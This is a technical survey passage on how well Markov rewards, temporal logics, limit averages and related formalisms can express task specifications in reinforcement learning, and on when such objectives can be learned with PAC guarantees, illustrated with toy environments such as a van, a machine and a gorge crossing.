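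To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew and as their policies became less alike, and more sets were expressible in the loose sense than in the strict one. The same pattern appears on a small scale in the van example, where the only inexpressible pairs are those whose policies differ in both states. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

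Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the method had produced. The environment was a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable set contained two policies that were very cautious near the fire. In 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward favours other policies. The comparison doesn't show that the designed reward is better in general, since the method had both the environment and the desired policies as input.

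### Too few levels, or choices priced separately

A formula could not rank the three roads to gold, silver and bronze because it had only two levels for three outcomes. Markov rewards have more than the two levels the van's task needs, but they fail because they must give an evening route the same reward whichever route the van took that morning.

The van's four deterministic policies have 75 possible rankings, including those with ties. Formulas can produce 15 of them, as they can for any four distinct trajectories. Markov rewards can produce 17, whether discounted or averaged. These 17 consist of 8 strict rankings, 4 in which the middle two policies tie, 4 in which only one of the two rounds matters, and the complete tie. Of these, formulas can produce only the complete tie and the 4 in which one round matters, so the two formalisms together cover 27 of the 75 rankings.

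These counts conflict with a table by Abel and Ho, which rates both average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. For these four policies, average reward produces the same rankings as discounted reward, and temporal logic can't produce 12 of them. The rating is right only in that each can express something, in some environment, that discounted reward can't.

A discount that varies from transition to transition would not help either. The fifth axiom in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, temporal γ-indifference, implies that putting the same transition in front of two histories cannot reverse their order. But the owner prefers evening e2 after m1 and evening e1 after m2.

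### Several rewards at once

A designer can also keep Markov rewards but use more than one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each policy several discounted values and accepts it if each value is at least its own lower bound. For the exclusive-or task, each use of action 2 gives 1 in the first reward and −1 in the second, and action 1 gives 0 in both. The lower bounds are 2 and −8, so a policy passes if its discounted count of action 2 is between 2 and 8. At γ = 0.9 this count is 0 for (1,1), 4.74 for (1,2), 5.26 for (2,1) and 10 for (2,2), so only the two acceptable policies pass.

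However, the bounds only restrict how much the van uses route 2 and don't require its two rounds to differ. A van that chooses its route by coin toss before every round also meets them, with an expected total of 5, although it takes the same route twice on half of all days. No other rewards and bounds would exclude it without also excluding (1,2) or (2,1), because its expected visits are the average of theirs. Miura proves that lower bounds can separate a finite set of good policies from a finite set of bad ones if and only if no bad policy's expected visits ρ are a weighted average of the good policies' visits. If all the policies are deterministic and no good policy has the same visits as a bad one, suitable bounds always exist and need at most one reward per bad policy.

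Miura also suggests that sets like this one violate the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Whether they do depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose one van tosses a coin before the first day and then follows (1,2) or (2,1) forever, and another chooses between (1,1) and (2,2) in the same way. Independence requires the first van to rank higher, but both have the same expected visits, so a person who compares policies only by expected visits must give up either independence or the task. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, there is no conflict, since the first van satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

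In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when several discounted rewards are combined into one objective, a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting policy ordering only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. This rules out a single Markov reward for nearly all cases of maximising the worst of several values, giving one reward strict priority over another, or maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold. For example, suppose one reward counts the van's uses of route 1, another counts its uses of route 2, and policies are ranked by the smaller discounted value. At γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies score 4.74 and both same-route policies score 0, an ordering that no single Markov reward can reproduce. However, the coin-tossing van scores higher still, at 5, so this objective has the same weakness as the bounds.

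Markov rewards are similarly limited in the attitudes to risk they can express. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less. Skalse and Abate show that, when γ is at least ½, no second Markov reward can transform the first reward's returns in this way. If two rewards rank all trajectories the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where every path ends in its own final state and the original reward is zero there, a designer who knows the tree can transform the returns in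 any way.

Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". If the designer knows the transition probabilities, some Markov reward gives the right ordering, for instance by penalising every state from which return is impossible. But if the task really depends on the transition probabilities, no single reward works for every possible set of them. LTL has the same difficulty. They point out that its formulas describe only what happens along a trajectory, so a designer who wants to require the ability to return must also work out in advance which states allow it.

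## Running a machine for a share of the time: what a limit average measures and a formula cannot

Unlike the delivery van's owner, who cared about how two choices fit together, the owner of a factory machine may care only about how often it runs. The machine's environment has one state and two actions, run and idle, which both lead back to that state. Running earns a reward of 1 and idling earns 0, so the limit average is the long-run share of steps at which the machine runs.

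A stationary policy runs the machine with the same probability p at every step, while a policy with memory can follow any schedule. The last column of the table gives the probability that the formula "run" is true, meaning that the machine runs at the first step.

| Policy | Limit average | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Probability of "run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Idle for 10 steps, then always run | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
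| Alternate, starting with run | ½ | 5.3 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | ½ | 5 | ½ |
| Run for 10 steps, then never again | 0 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Run once, then never again | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policies of always running the machine, alternating between running and not running it, and never running it have limit averages of 1, ½ and 0. Each policy generates a single trajectory, so no formula can rank all three strictly, as with the three certain roads.

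Adding up several formulas, which solved the problem for the roads, doesn't work here. For any number x from 0 to 1, some schedule runs the machine for exactly that share of the time. It runs the machine at step t whenever the whole-number part of (t + 1)x is larger than that of tx. Across trajectories, the limit average therefore takes infinitely many values, while a weighted sum of k formulas takes at most 2ᵏ.

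Discounted rewards fail for a different reason. At γ = 0.9, running for 10 steps and then idling forever scores 6.5, while idling for 10 steps and then running forever scores 3.5. The limit averages are 0 and 1, which rank the two policies in the opposite order. A higher γ corrects the order for this pair but not for all such pairs. At γ = 0.99, the order is wrong again when the first phase lasts 69 steps or more.

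Every other discounted reward has this problem, including those from reward machines. As n grows, the value of running for n steps and then idling forever approaches the value of always running, and the value of idling for n steps and then running forever approaches the value of never running. So if always running ranks above never running, then for large enough n the first policy, with a long-run share of 0, ranks above the second, with a share of 1.

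### When every policy is stationary

If we consider only stationary policies, all three formalisms can produce the same ordering. A policy that runs the machine with probability p at each step has a limit average of p, a discounted value of 10p at γ = 0.9, and a probability p of satisfying the formula "run". The formula depends only on the first step, but a stationary policy has the same probability of running the machine at every step, so that probability is also the long-run share of time the machine runs.

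A policy with memory can act differently at the first step than in the long run. A policy that runs the machine once and then idles forever satisfies the formula with probability 1, although its long-run share of time running is 0. A policy that idles for 10 steps and then runs the machine forever never satisfies the formula, although its share is 1.

The negative results of Subramani and colleagues still hold when policies have memory. None of LTL, limit averages and discounted Markov rewards can express either of the other two.

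Some of Subramani and colleagues' positive results for stationary policies fail when policies have memory. For stationary policies, any ordering that a reward machine produces is also an ordering of the policies' discounted expected visits. With memory, this is no longer true. Suppose one policy tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to run or idle, and another tosses it once and follows that result forever. At every step, both run with probability ½, so their expected visits are equal. But a reward machine can give a reward of 1 whenever an action repeats the previous one. At γ = 0.9, the policy with a single toss then has an expected discounted return of 9, and the other has 4.5. In their hierarchy for stationary policies, Subramani and colleagues place orderings of expected visits near the top and reward machines near the bottom. Their table for policies with memory leaves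 some comparisons open.

### Why no finite automaton can check a share

A less demanding task is to separate trajectories in which the machine runs at least half the time from all others. No LTL formula can do this, even though the task needs only two levels and a formula has two, true and false. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton with finitely many states, and no such automaton can separate these trajectories.

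Suppose an automaton with k states accepts exactly the trajectories in which the machine runs at least half the time. Consider the trajectory in which the machine runs for m steps, idles for m steps, and repeats this forever, where m is larger than k.

1. The long-run share is ½, so the automaton accepts.
2. Each idle block has more steps than the automaton has states, so during the block the automaton must return to a state it has already been in. The idle steps between the two visits form a loop.
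3. Insert one extra copy of this loop into each idle block. The automaton goes round the loop once more and then continues as before. It visits the same states infinitely often as it did originally, and acceptance depends only on those states, so it still accepts.
4. Each cycle now has m run steps and at least m + 1 idle steps, so the share is at most m/(2m + 1), which is less than ½. The automaton has accepted a trajectory that it should reject.

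With m = 10, for example, the share falls from 0.5 to at most 10/21, or about 0.48.

The same method shows that an automaton cannot even separate a share of 1 from a share of 0. Suppose every idle block lasts m steps and the run blocks last 1, 2, 3, … steps, so that the share approaches 1. Inserting j² extra copies of the loop into the j-th idle block makes the share fall towards 0, but doesn't change whether the automaton accepts the trajectory. After 100 cycles with the extra loops, the machine has run for 5,050 steps and idled for more than 338,000.

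These proofs need infinitely many trajectories, because for any finite list of them, some formula is true of exactly those on the list in which the machine runs at least half the time. A designer can also use a stricter requirement that LTL can express, such as □(run ∨ ○ run), which is true when the machine never idles twice in a row and therefore runs at least half the time. Always running and alternating both satisfy this formula, but repeating 10 run steps followed by 10 idle steps does not, although the machine still runs half the time.

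Restricting the comparison to stationary policies doesn't help with this task. A stationary policy has a long-run share of p with probability 1, so the desired ordering ties all policies with p ≥ ½ and ranks them above all those with p < ½, which also tie. The policy and an automaton for the formula form a finite Markov chain. For p strictly between 0 and 1, changing p changes the probabilities of the chain's moves but not which moves are possible. The probability that the automaton accepts is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in p, which cannot jump at ½. A formula's value can jump only at p = 0 or p = 1, as the value of "never leave" did in the room with the locking door. Limit-average and discounted Markov rewards can't produce the ordering either, because in this environment either higher p is always better, lower p is always better, or all policies tie.

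### Running at every second step

Finite automata can express some requirements that LTL cannot. One example is that the machine must run at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may do anything at the odd steps. An automaton needs three states to check this: one for even steps, one for odd steps, and one that it enters permanently if the machine idles at an even step.

A tempting formula is

run ∧ □(run → ○ idle) ∧ □(idle → ○ run).

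It allows only strict alternation, however, so it is false of a machine that always runs, even though such a machine meets the requirement. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no formula expresses the requirement. He considered trajectories with a single interruption. Here, the machine runs from step 0 through step i − 1, idles at step i, and then runs forever. This trajectory meets the requirement if i is odd and violates it if i is even. Wolper proved that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these trajectories with i greater than n. A formula with five "next" operators, for example, cannot be false for i = 6 and true for i = 7.

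The proof starts with atoms and works up to larger formulas. The theorem holds for an atom because the machine runs at step 0 in all of these trajectories. If formulas have the same truth value in all of these trajectories, so do their combinations under "not", "and" and "or". ○φ is true for i exactly when φ is true for i − 1, and φ has one fewer "next", so the theorem still applies to φ. To evaluate φ U ψ, we move forward one step at a time, checking φ and ψ for i, i − 1 and so on down to n + 1. By assumption the answers are the same each time, so a longer opening stretch doesn't change the result.

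A designer can avoid this limitation by giving the environment a clock. The van's environment already has one, since it alternates between morning and evening, and □ ¬m2 requires route 1 every morning. Wolper instead extended the logic with an operator for each right-linear grammar, a set of rules that generates a sequence one symbol at a time. One grammar produces the pattern "run, anything, run, anything, …". Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable remains PSPACE-complete with this extension. Neither a clock nor a grammar would make it possible to express "at least half the time", which would require a counter without an upper limit.

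This too depends on the class of policies. A stationary policy with p below 1 eventually idles at an even step with probability 1. Among stationary policies, "run at every even step" therefore gives the same ordering as □ run, which is an LTL formula.

### Shares that never settle

Suppose the machine runs for 1 step, idles for 2, runs for 4, idles for 8, and keeps alternating, with each block twice as long as the last. The table shows the share of total time it has spent running by the end of each block.

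| Block | Steps so far | Run steps so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| idle 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| run 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| idle 8 | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| run 16 | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| idle 32 | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The share is exactly ⅓ after every idle block and approaches ⅔ after the run blocks, so it has no limit. The same is true of the ferry that stayed longer and longer on alternate banks.

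The lower limit (liminf) exists for every policy, and for the doubling policy it is ⅓. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) use the lower limit for this reason in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, and add that all their results also hold with the upper limit. The choice can still change a ranking. The doubling policy has an upper limit of ⅔, while tossing a coin at every step gives ½ under either definition, so the coin policy ranks above the doubling policy under the lower limit and below it under the upper limit.

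The doubling policy is also a counterexample to the step in Proposition B.13 where Subramani and colleagues infer convergence from bounded rewards. The step is valid for stationary policies and for policies with finite memory, because such a policy and the environment together form a finite Markov chain. This reasoning doesn't cover the doubling policy, which needs unlimited memory to count its blocks.

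### Temporal logic with frequencies

A logic can include frequencies directly. Forejt and Krčál (2015), in *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, add an operator Gᵖ to LTL, where G is their symbol for "always". Gᵖ φ is true of a trajectory if φ holds at a share of at least p of its steps:

lim inf (1/N) · (number of steps before N at which φ holds) ≥ p as N → ∞.

With p = ½, the formula Gᵖ run is true exactly when the machine runs at least half the time. It also produces the ordering of stationary policies with a jump at ½, which LTL, limit-average and discounted Markov rewards cannot produce.

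Frequency LTL still can't replace the limit average. Each of its formulas is only true or false, so, like an ordinary formula, it cannot rank all three of always running, alternating and never running. A sum of 100 formulas, with thresholds of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, measures each trajectory's share rounded down to a whole percentage point, but policies whose shares round down to the same percentage tie.

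Requiring a minimum share of running time on each trajectory is different from requiring it in expectation. The policy that tosses a coin once and the policy that tosses it at every step both have a limit average of ½. Tossing at every step keeps the machine running at least 40% of the time with probability 1, but tossing once does so with probability only ½, because half of its trajectories never run the machine. An owner of many machines may care only about the average, while an owner of one machine may prefer the threshold on each trajectory.

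The operator can apply to any formula, not just an atom. Forejt and Krčál give the example of a network service that must answer queries immediately but sometimes shuts down for maintenance. With p = 0.95, the requirement is

□◇ maintenance ∧ Gᵖ(query → ○ response).

Suppose a service must go into maintenance infinitely often, and the steps at which a query arrives without getting an immediate response must make up no more than 5% of all steps. LTL can express the first requirement but not the second.

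For a fixed stationary policy, computing the probability of a frequency formula is no harder in general than for LTL, and takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The method first finds the sets of states that a run never leaves once it enters them. In each set, the long-run frequency of φ is the sum, over the states, of the long-run share of time spent in the state times the probability that φ holds from it. The method then replaces Gᵖ φ with "eventually reach a set where this frequency is at least p", which is an ordinary LTL formula. If the policy runs the machine with probability q at each step, "run now and at the next step" has frequency q², which is at least ¼ exactly when q is at least ½.

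Forejt and Krčál point out that proving this method correct takes some care, because whether φ holds at one step may depend on whether it holds at nearby steps. The usual law of large numbers assumes independence, so they use a version for events whose dependence fades quickly as the steps move apart.

Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose the machine must idle infinitely often but run with a frequency of 1:

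□◇ idle ∧ G¹ run.

A policy that idles only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies this formula with certainty. A policy with finite memory satisfies it with probability 0, because its trajectories eventually either stop idling or idle for a positive share of the time. Forejt and Krčál use a similar example to prove that frequency LTL may require infinite memory, whereas finite memory is always enough for LTL. A designer who maximises an average subject to a formula faces the same difficulty, as discussed in "Visiting a petrol station exactly once".

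Their algorithm for finding policies covers only formulas in which every frequency threshold is 1 and "not" applies only to atoms, so it doesn't cover the 95% requirement. The policies it finds alternate between two phases. In one, the policy collects steps at which φ can still come true, and in the other, it makes φ true for those steps and satisfies the rest of the formula. The collecting phases grow longer so that their share of the time approaches 1. Earlier logics also had an "until" operator with a frequency, which can encode unbounded counters and makes most questions about the logic undecidable. Research on such logics continues, for example in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Series of Events* (2026).

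### Automata that compute averages

A limit-average automaton, also called a mean-payoff automaton, gives each of its transitions a number called a weight. The value of a trajectory is the lower limit of the running average of the weights along it. For the machine, an automaton with one state is enough, with a weight of 1 for running and 0 for idling. Unlike a formula of frequency LTL, this automaton gives three different values to always running, alternating and never running.

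Chatterjee and colleagues show that any limit-average automaton with rational weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent one whose weights are all 0 or 1, so the limit average can always be read as the long-run frequency of steps with weight 1. For example, a weight of ½ at every step has the same average as weights that alternate between 1 and 0. This equivalence fails for discounted sums.

A threshold turns the values back into a yes-or-no test. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no ordinary finite automaton can perform some of these tests, such as "at least half the time". But an ordinary finite automaton can perform the test if the original automaton is deterministic and every trajectory's value is at least some fixed distance from the threshold. For example, if the weight is 1 until the machine first idles and 0 forever after, the only possible values are 1 and 0, and a threshold of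 ½ accepts the same trajectories as □ run. Small changes to the weights also leave the results of such a test unchanged. In the machine's original automaton, shares can be arbitrarily close to ½, so the loop-repetition proof applies.

In the other direction, some simple formulas cannot be expressed as a threshold on any limit average. One example is □◇ run, which requires the machine to run infinitely often. Suppose a deterministic limit-average automaton gave a value of at least η to exactly the trajectories that satisfy this formula. Idling forever from any reachable state violates the formula, so it must give less than η. There are finitely many states, so the highest of these idling values, v, is also less than η. If the machine runs for single steps separated by longer and longer idle blocks, the limit average is at most v, and therefore below η, even though the trajectory satisfies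 the formula.

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the sum, maximum or minimum of two deterministic limit-average automata may not be the value of any such automaton. The doubling schedule shows one obstacle to adding them. Its lower shares of running and idling are each ⅓, which adds up to ⅔, but an automaton that gives a reward of 1 for either action has a value of 1.

*Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* (2010) solves this by allowing the combinations themselves as specifications. In the definition given in *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression* (2011), an expression combines the lower or upper limit averages of deterministic automata using operations such as sum and maximum. Algorithms can compare two expressions and compute the distance between them, though with high worst-case complexity. The 2010 paper leaves open whether discounted sums have a comparable class.

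## A slow certain route against a quick gamble: choosing the best policy when probabilities are unknown

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities before choosing a formula or a reward. In reinforcement learning they are usually unknown, so the same specification has to work whatever they turn out to be.

An agent on a ledge has to reach the far side of a gorge. If it jumps, it lands on the far side with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into the gorge. If it waits for one step, a cable car comes with probability ε and takes it across safely. Otherwise, it stays on the ledge and can choose again. Once the agent is on the far side or in the gorge, it stays there forever.

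The formula ◇ goal, where "goal" is true of every step that ends on the far side, ranks waiting first for every positive ε. An agent that always waits gets across with probability 1, even if crossing takes a billion steps on average, while an agent that jumps gets across with probability 0.9.

Now suppose that arriving earns a discounted reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. Jumping is worth 0.9. The value W of always waiting satisfies W = ε + (1 − ε)γW, which gives

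W = ε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.01, waiting is worth 0.50 with γ = 0.99, so the agent jumps. With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth 0.91, so the agent waits for the cable car. But if ε falls to 0.001, waiting is worth only 0.50 even with γ = 0.999, so the agent jumps. For any γ < 1, the agent jumps when ε is below 0.9(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ), the value at which W = 0.9.

| γ | The agent jumps if ε is below | Average wait at that ε |
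|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 12 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.0089 | 112 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.00090 | 1,112 steps |

The cutoff is positive for every discount factor γ below 1, so there is always some ε for which maximizing discounted reward selects the wrong policy. Limit-average reward has no cutoff. If each step on the far side earns 1 and every other step earns 0, then for any ε, a policy's limit average equals its probability of getting across.

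### Is there a cable car at all?

Other discounted rewards do better than a reward for arriving. If the only reward is −1 for falling, waiting is worth 0 and jumping is worth −0.1, so waiting correctly ranks above jumping for every positive ε and every γ. This reward gives the wrong order at ε = 0, when there is no cable car. An agent that waits then never gets across, so it should jump, but waiting still has the higher value.

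Combining the two rewards moves the cutoff but doesn't remove it. Suppose arriving earns 1 and falling costs K, so that jumping is worth 0.9 − 0.1K. At ε = 0 waiting is worth nothing, so jumping is better only if K is below 9. With K = 8, jumping is worth 0.1, and at γ = 0.99 the cutoff for ε falls from 0.083 to 0.0011. The agent still wrongly jumps when ε is positive but below this cutoff.

A designer who knows ε can therefore always find a discounted reward that makes the right policy best. The reward penalises the fall if ε is positive and rewards the arrival if ε is zero, but no single reward works in both cases.

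Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, uses a small grid to show how much a robot's success can depend on the size of such a penalty. The robot, which slips on a tenth of its moves, should reach a flag without stepping on water. Its probability of doing so is highest when the penalty for water is roughly between 0.5 and 4. The probability is close to zero when the penalty is very small, because the robot walks through the water, or very large, because it never leaves its starting tile. This range also changes when the discount factor γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9.

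### Why no discounted reward can replace the formula

Alur and colleagues prove that "eventually goal" has no optimality-preserving translation into discounted rewards. Since "eventually goal" is an LTL formula, no such translation exists for LTL as a whole. Their environment is almost the same as the ledge, except that an agent that decides to wait can't switch later. They show that for any discounted reward, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximizes the reward doesn't maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

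1. Suppose first that the jump always succeeds and the cable car never comes. Jumping reaches the goal with probability 1 and waiting with probability 0, so the reward must value jumping more highly, by some gap d.
2. Because of the discount, there is a step n after which all later rewards together are worth only a small fraction of d.
3. Now let ε be positive, but so small that the cable car almost certainly doesn't come before step n. This barely changes the value of waiting.
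4. Lower the jump's chance of success to slightly below 1. This barely changes the value of jumping, which still ranks first.
5. The formula now ranks waiting first, because waiting reaches the goal with probability 1 and jumping does not.

The proof also covers reward machines and even rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety formulas such as "never fall".

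Step 2 fails under a limit average because there is no time after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. For "reach" and "avoid" formulas, Alur and colleagues give a limit-average reward machine whose value equals the probability of satisfying the formula in every environment. "Visiting a petrol station exactly once" covers the other formulas.

### A million waits without a cable car

Choosing the best policy for every ε is hard when the agent must learn ε from experience. Suppose the agent knows everything about the gorge except ε, waits a million times, and never sees a cable car. It should jump if ε is 0 but wait if ε is one in a billion. Even if ε is one in a billion, the probability of seeing no cable car in a million waits is 0.999, so the agent can barely tell the two cases apart.

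It could hedge by choosing once, at random, to jump with probability J or otherwise wait forever. It then crosses with probability 0.9J if ε is 0, and about 1 − 0.1J if ε is tiny. The best hedge is J = 0.9, which gives 0.81 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, each 0.09 below the best policy for that case. No policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall, and a larger sample doesn't help, because ε could be smaller still.

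In learning theory, an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy within a given tolerance of the best one. The number of samples it needs may depend on δ, the tolerance, the task, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. On the ledge, no algorithm can give this guarantee for ◇ goal with a tolerance below 0.09. Each policy has the same value under the limit average as under the formula, so the guarantee is impossible for the limit average too. Yang notes that average rewards in general have no PAC guarantee without extra assumptions about the environment.

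With discounted rewards, a small enough error in ε has little effect on how good the chosen policy is. If γ = 0.999 and the agent is rewarded for arriving, an ε of one in a billion makes waiting worth about 0.000001, so the agent should jump whether ε is zero or one in a billion. More generally, the simulation lemma shows that under a discounted reward, a policy that is best in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly best in the environment itself. The formula has no such property. The best policy for an ε of one in a billion is never to jump, and that policy satisfies the formula with probability 0 if ε is actually 0.

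Alur and colleagues use this difference to rule out a larger class of repairs. A designer might change the environment as well as the specification, for example by adding memory, final states or coin tosses with known odds. They allow any change that the learner can simulate by acting in the original environment, taking at most one step there for each step in the changed environment. They require a conversion to discounted rewards that makes every sufficiently good policy for the reward nearly best for the formula.

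The ledge example shows why this is impossible. Changing ε from 0 to one in a billion changes the probabilities in the modified environment by at most one in a billion. By the simulation lemma, the best discounted policy for the tiny ε is nearly best for ε = 0, so when ε = 0 it should almost always get across by jumping. But a correct conversion for the tiny ε returns a policy that never jumps. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a conversion could work if one step in the modified environment can use an unlimited number of steps in the original.

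### Which formulas can be learned

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies exactly which formulas have a PAC guarantee. The argument uses a pair of environments in which not knowing the probabilities does more harm than on the ledge. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action takes it to a good state with probability p, the other takes it to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to the good state.

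Until the learner sees the agent leave, its data look the same in both environments. Any policy's probabilities of reaching the good state in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within less than ½ of the best in both. A learner that has seen no departure must therefore fail at least half the time in one of them. After N samples, the probability of having seen none is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the learner needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

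N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough.

The same argument applies to every formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps always determine whether it is true. For any other formula, there is a repeating run that the agent can depart from after any number of steps to change the verdict. Waiting forever violates ◇ goal, for example, but the agent can satisfy the formula by reaching the goal after any number of waits. Similarly, an agent that has satisfied □ stay so far can violate it at any later step. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two environments so that staying in the starting state repeats such a run, one exit continues it and the other changes the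 verdict. Learning the formula then requires learning which action leads to which exit.

Finitary formulas can be learned with a PAC guarantee. The learner runs an automaton alongside the environment and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts within H steps, which turns the task into an ordinary reward problem with a deadline. The delivery van's formula m1 ↔ ○ e2 is finitary, and so is "stay for the first 1,000 steps". But finitary formulas can still take many samples to learn. The sample bound in Yang's thesis grows with the size of the automaton and has terms that grow with the third and fourth powers of H.

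Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL on the formula "eventually reach the good state". They used five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each combination, they estimated how often the algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For one of the algorithms, they plot this success rate rising from 0 to 1 at every value of p, but the rise takes more samples when p is smaller. They describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. However, each value of p was smaller than the last by the same factor, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential. The other algorithms, and a second task on a grid, gave similar results.

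Yang's thesis extends the positive half of this result beyond LTL. It proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, which means that for any tolerance there is a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory can't change the value by more than that tolerance. The learner can then ignore the later steps. Finitary formulas and discounted sums of bounded rewards both satisfy this condition. If the learner must also be a program that finishes in bounded time, it is enough for the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its value to any required precision from a finite part of the trajectory. In both cases the number of samples is bounded but, unlike in the 2021 result, it need not be polynomial.

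For objectives such as ◇ goal, Yang proposes a weaker standard, limit PAC-learnability. An objective meets it if a sequence of learnable objectives approximates it so that near-optimal policies for the approximations become near-optimal for the original. On the ledge, the approximations could be discounted rewards for arriving, with γ rising towards 1. For each positive ε, the approximations give the correct choice from some point in the sequence onward, but a designer who doesn't know ε can't tell where that point is.

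### Operators that expire at random

One response is to stop evaluating formulas over an unlimited future. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the operators of LTL with versions that expire with a fixed probability μ at each step. ◇_μ goal means that the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and □_μ stay means that it stays until the operator expires. The language is called geometric LTL (GLTL) because the time until an operator expires has a geometric distribution.

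In the room with the locking door, □ stay gives the same value to all stationary policies that may leave. With μ = 0.001, □_μ stay distinguishes them, giving 0.009 when the probability of leaving is 0.1, 0.09 when it is 0.01, and almost 1 when it is one in a billion. The value of □_μ stay is also less sensitive to the environment, since a small error in an estimated probability of leaving changes it by at most about 1/μ times the error.

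Littman and colleagues also give an example where GLTL succeeds and a simple reward fails. One action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. The task is to reach the goal without entering a bad state, so the second action is better for every p below 1. Let γ = 0.8, and suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state. With p = 0.1, the second action has the higher expected reward for any r above 0.16. With p = 0.3, it doesn't for any positive r, because being stuck gives a total discounted reward of −5r, and a 30% chance of that lowers the expected reward by 1.5r, while the first action's single bad step lowers it by only r.

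The second action is optimal under the GLTL formula ¬bad U_μ goal for every p below 1. (The paper's text has the first action here, but that action always violates the formula.) The formula's advantage over the simple reward comes from one bit of memory that records whether the agent has entered a bad state. A reward machine could store the same bit.

However, the random deadline brings back the problem on the ledge. The operator is still active at step k with probability (1 − μ)ᵏ, so the value of ◇_μ goal equals a discounted reward for arriving, with γ = 1 − μ. With μ = 0.01, the agent jumps whenever ε is below 0.083. A GLTL formula has the same meaning in every environment, but its optimal policy can differ from that of the LTL formula it resembles. If the designer has a deadline of about 100 steps, jumping may be the right choice.

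Littman and colleagues demonstrate the language on two grids of 25 states, where an agent must reach a red square without touching blue and then go to a green one. Moves go astray 2% of the time. Adding the memory needed to track the formula gives each problem 98 states. In the second grid, the best policy goes around a blue barrier to reach red and then straight through the barrier to green, since blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red. They computed the best policies from known probabilities, so the demonstrations didn't test learning. Yang later proved in a thesis that GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable.

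### Discounting only at accepting events

Another family of methods keeps the LTL formula and converts it into an automaton that accepts a run if the run visits certain accepting states infinitely often. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces the approach to a 2014 method by Sadigh and colleagues, for which later work found counterexamples. According to the paper, that method and its successors have parameters, and the policies they rank best are guaranteed to be best for the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

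*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) turns the task into reaching a single final state. As Alur and colleagues describe the method, each visit to an accepting state sends the run to the final state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its probability of ever getting there. On the ledge, every step on the far side is accepting, so an agent that gets across reaches the final state with probability 1. Waiting does not lower this probability, so maximising it gives the correct policy for every ε.

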